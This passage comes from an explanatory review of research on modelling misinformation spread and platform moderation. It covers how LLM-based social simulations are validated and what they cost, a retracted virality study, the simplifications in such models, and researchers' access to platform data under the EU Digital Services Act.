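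Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable. Another seven relied mainly on such checks. Some teams asked a language model to judge whether another model's output was realistic. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older simulations. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted some differently.

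Researchers often check whether a simulation reproduces a well-known social pattern. In two of the fake news simulations, simulated users' personalities affected what they shared in much the same way as in earlier research on people. With language models, this match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the training data probably included that research. The model may be repeating those findings, and it could still respond unrealistically to a new kind of warning label.

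Comparisons with human data are more informative, partly because they can show that a simulation is wrong. One study in the review simulated the "herd effect" on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later reactions. The effect was stronger among simulated users than among people. A moderation study that used such users might therefore exaggerate both how fast a popular falsehood spreads and how much an early intervention slows it.

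Larooij and Törnberg also found that many teams tested the wrong thing. Whether posts sound human matters little in a simulation meant to show how a feed algorithm affects sharing. The team should instead compare how simulated users and people share posts, form ties and respond to repeated exposure. Choi and colleagues compared sharing in this way and found that simulated respondents shared almost only what they believed.

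Most of the 35 studies ran their simulation only once, partly because of cost, so it is unclear whether their results are stable or due to chance. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 users each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to a language model. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, one run cost about $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1 (the review prints half a million, apparently by mistake). A threshold model, by contrast, can run thousands of times on an ordinary computer.

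A simulation's results can depend on which language model it uses, so repeating a run with the same model is not enough to show that they can be trusted. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that the same design change shifted the results by 76 percentage points with one leading model and by 1 point with another.

Larooij and Törnberg want researchers, at a minimum, to test the outcome or mechanism the model is about, use data from people, and report several runs with some variation in the main settings. They suggest teams could first show that a simulation works in one narrow setting, or find ways to explain why its simulated users behave as they do. Until then, they think such simulations may be most useful for trying out ideas early in a project. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* is more optimistic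 about the method's future and considers its main problems solvable, but for now it also recommends the method for pilot and exploratory studies.

### The case for simple models

Some modellers build a simple model to find out whether a few rules are enough to produce a pattern, rather than to forecast what a platform will do. The best-known example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing segregation, in which even a mild preference for similar neighbours can divide a city. Larooij and Törnberg describe such models as thought experiments, simple enough for a reader to follow every step from the rules to the result. Adding realistic detail can make a model less useful for this purpose.

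Törnberg's threshold model can be defended without Twitter data, because its main claim is that a cluster can help a complex contagion to spread, and one clear example is enough to show that this is possible. The same defence does not support a claim that a moderator would reduce the spread of misinformation by 30%, because that number depends on how real people behave.

Simple models can also mislead people about causes. Critics of Schelling's model of segregation point out that it leaves out racist institutions and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to certain neighbourhoods. A city council that relied on the model alone might try to change residents' preferences and ignore the banks. Similarly, a model in which misinformation spreads only through echo chambers will make measures against echo chambers look effective, whatever causes the spread on real platforms.

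Comparing models built on different assumptions can reduce this risk. Early action works better than late action in the threshold models, in the model fitted to election rumours and in the simulation of takedown delays, so that result probably does not depend on the details of any one model. The effect of clustering is less certain, since clustering matters a great deal in Törnberg's model and hardly at all in SimSoM.

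### A retracted explanation for viral misinformation

The history of SimSoM, the simulated feed described earlier, shows how a match with real data can mislead. Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) built an early version for *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, to study why false news spreads even if most people prefer the truth. They simulated 1,000 users with an average of 20 connections each, who posted and reshared much as users do in SimSoM. Unlike SimSoM's users, they were more likely to reshare higher-quality messages, but they could choose only from the messages they saw.

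The team set the model's two main parameters from real data. Among a million Twitter users, new posts averaged about 75% of activity, and reshares made up the rest. In about ten million scrolling sessions on the blogging platform Tumblr, users stopped at about 14 posts on average. When the simulated users varied as much as real ones, the paper reported a rank correlation of only 0.17 between a message's quality and its popularity. Ignoring ties, this means the better of two random messages would be the more popular one only about 58% of the time.

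The prediction seemed to fit data from Facebook. The team compared how often users had shared 742 articles that supported true claims or debunked false ones with how often they had shared 383 articles that supported false claims or disputed true ones. Both groups were equally likely to go viral. Too many posts and too little attention seemed able to explain the spread of misinformation, without echo chambers or gullible users.

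The explanation depended on an error in the analysis. The researchers found the error, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 7 January 2019, about 18 months after publishing it. According to an editor's note on Akpan's PBS report, *Study retracted* (2017), the reasons were a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, told BuzzFeed News for *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that the team itself had asked for the retraction as soon as it found the error. Masterson's headline, *Fake news journal paper revealed as fake news*, is unfair because the researchers had not tried to deceive anyone.

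The editor's note adds that part of the result still holds. In the model, information overload makes people more likely to share low-quality posts, but limited attention alone cannot make those posts as popular as better ones. To reproduce the Facebook data, Lou and colleagues had to add fake accounts that publish low-quality posts. With a few such accounts among the users' contacts, low-quality posts became as popular as better ones. When more users followed the fake accounts, or the fake accounts' posts were more appealing, low-quality posts became more popular than better ones, as another study had found on Twitter.

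This second match is also limited evidence, because the model could have matched almost any result. Depending on two settings, it can make low-quality messages less popular than good ones, equally popular or more popular. But Lou and colleagues also found that, in both the model and the Twitter data, human sharing of low-quality content grew more than proportionally with sharing by bots. This similarity makes the explanation more plausible, but does not show that bots caused the pattern on Facebook.

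The two explanations also lead to different policies. If overload is the main cause, reducing the number of posts should help, whoever wrote them. If fake accounts are the main cause, a platform needs to find and remove them, because limiting everyone's posts would help much less.

Other simulations have had similar problems. Larooij and Törnberg write that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings came from software bugs. Publishing the code helps, but Qiu and colleagues had published theirs and the error still lasted a year and a half. An independent team might have found it sooner by rebuilding the model from its description.

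### Gaps between the models and real platforms

Most of the simplifications in these models probably make moderation look more effective than it would be on a real platform. The direction of the error is unclear for thresholds and network size.

None of the threshold models in the table bases its thresholds on measurements of real users, although a small change in the threshold can greatly change how far a claim spreads. In the Salerno model, a slow moderator helped at a medium threshold but made little difference at a low or high one, so a wrong threshold could make the moderator's benefit look too large or too small. Thresholds are hard to measure. Researchers could record how often people share a claim after one, two or three of their contacts have shared it, but people with many contacts who shared the claim may already have been more inclined to believe it.

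The size of the network also affects the estimate. With 100 users, a claim starts with about 9 to 15 believers, and the moderator can fix the opinions of five users at a time. On a platform with 100 million users, the same proportions would mean 9 to 15 million initial believers, which is an unrealistic head start for the claim. The moderator could also fix five million opinions at a time, which is equally unrealistic. It is unclear which of these affects the estimate more. Nematzadeh and colleagues also found that some clustering helps a claim in much larger networks, so that pattern does not depend on the network being this small.

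In most of the models that test moderation, users cannot change their contacts. These models probably overstate the benefit of bans, because real followers of a banned account can look for a similar one. They could also understate the benefit of labels, because some real users might unfollow an account after seeing several warnings on its posts.

Assuming perfect detection also usually overstates the benefit of moderation, since a real platform would miss some false posts and act on some accurate ones. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues is an exception. In their example, false articles reach more users when the platform removes 40% of misinformation than when it removes 20%, so a detector that missed half of the articles it was meant to find could do better than one that found them all.

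News from outside the platform can also make moderation less effective. The simulation by Verdolotti and colleagues leaves out such news, and it differed most from the real data when Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and expanded its vaccination campaign that spring. Suppose 60% of false posts during a news event come from users resharing one another's posts, and 40% come from people reacting to the news independently. A measure that stopped all resharing would prevent 60% of the false posts, but a model without news events would predict a 100% reduction. Leaving out such events therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of measures aimed at resharing or at a few accounts.

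Finally, the spreaders in these models rarely adapt to moderation. If a platform bans an account for 120 days, a simple model counts 120 days of posts as prevented. If the owner returns after 20 days with a new account and half the audience, the ban prevents the equivalent of 20 + 100/2 = 70 days, or 58% of the estimate. Spreaders can also change tactics. In the simulation by Lou and colleagues, fake accounts that already had many followers did less damage by concentrating on popular users than by seeking followers at random. An operator who noticed this would switch to seeking followers at random, so a platform that protected only its most popular users could leave everyone else exposed to the more harmful tactic.

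These errors can reinforce one another. For example, followers of banned accounts may turn to the accounts that a detector misses, so a platform cannot correct an estimate by subtracting a fixed percentage for each error.

### What data can researchers obtain?

Closing these gaps requires data from platforms, and outsiders now have less of it than when researchers collected the data for the Twitter models. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Other teams will therefore struggle to update the Twitter models for today's X.

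The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from the largest platforms, those that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Article 40 of the Act has separate rules for public and non-public data. The European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Platforms on the list must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public health.

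Article 40(12) covers public data, and researchers apply to the platform itself. In a decision against X, the Commission found that the company had obstructed this access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* reports that platforms may not use fees to restrict this research or reject people only because they don't belong to an institution. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms also may not use their contracts to ban scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. In practice, X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters.

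Researchers can use public data to compare what people posted before and after a rule change, and to check whether a model would have reproduced the difference. They usually cannot see which users saw a post or whether the platform demoted it, so it is hard to measure thresholds or to tell whether a post failed to spread because of moderation or because few people found it interesting.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could fill some of those gaps. Applicants need to belong to a research institution, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) allows research that assesses how well platforms reduce systemic risks, so a test of moderation could qualify. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to approve the application. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán,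 which also requests the data from the platform on the researcher's behalf (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

So far this route has produced very little. The European Commission reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In mid-September they had not yet approved any, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises. Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and researchers must apply separately for each platform, which makes it especially hard to study users who move between platforms. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed*, which is meant to help other applicants.

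The most useful non-public data may be the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives randomly chosen users a different version of a feature. Researchers asked for these results while the EU was preparing the detailed rules. With access to them, a team could fit its model to data from before an old test, publish a prediction and only then look at the result. This would be almost as convincing as predicting a future change, if the team did not already know the outcome.

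Most A/B tests would miss effects that appear only when a moderation measure applies to everyone. To test a model of spread, researchers would need cases where a platform changed the rules for a whole community or country at once. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to data but does not let them make platforms run such an experiment.

Researchers can run some tests without waiting for regulators. They could use a browser extension to change what volunteers see, as Piccardi and colleagues did, and check a model's predictions about how individuals respond. X also publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes. Before X next changes its scoring rule, researchers could predict how many more notes will appear and on which subjects, then compare the prediction with the published data. That would test a model of how opposing camps rate corrections, but predicting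 the effect on the spread of false posts would also require data on reposts.
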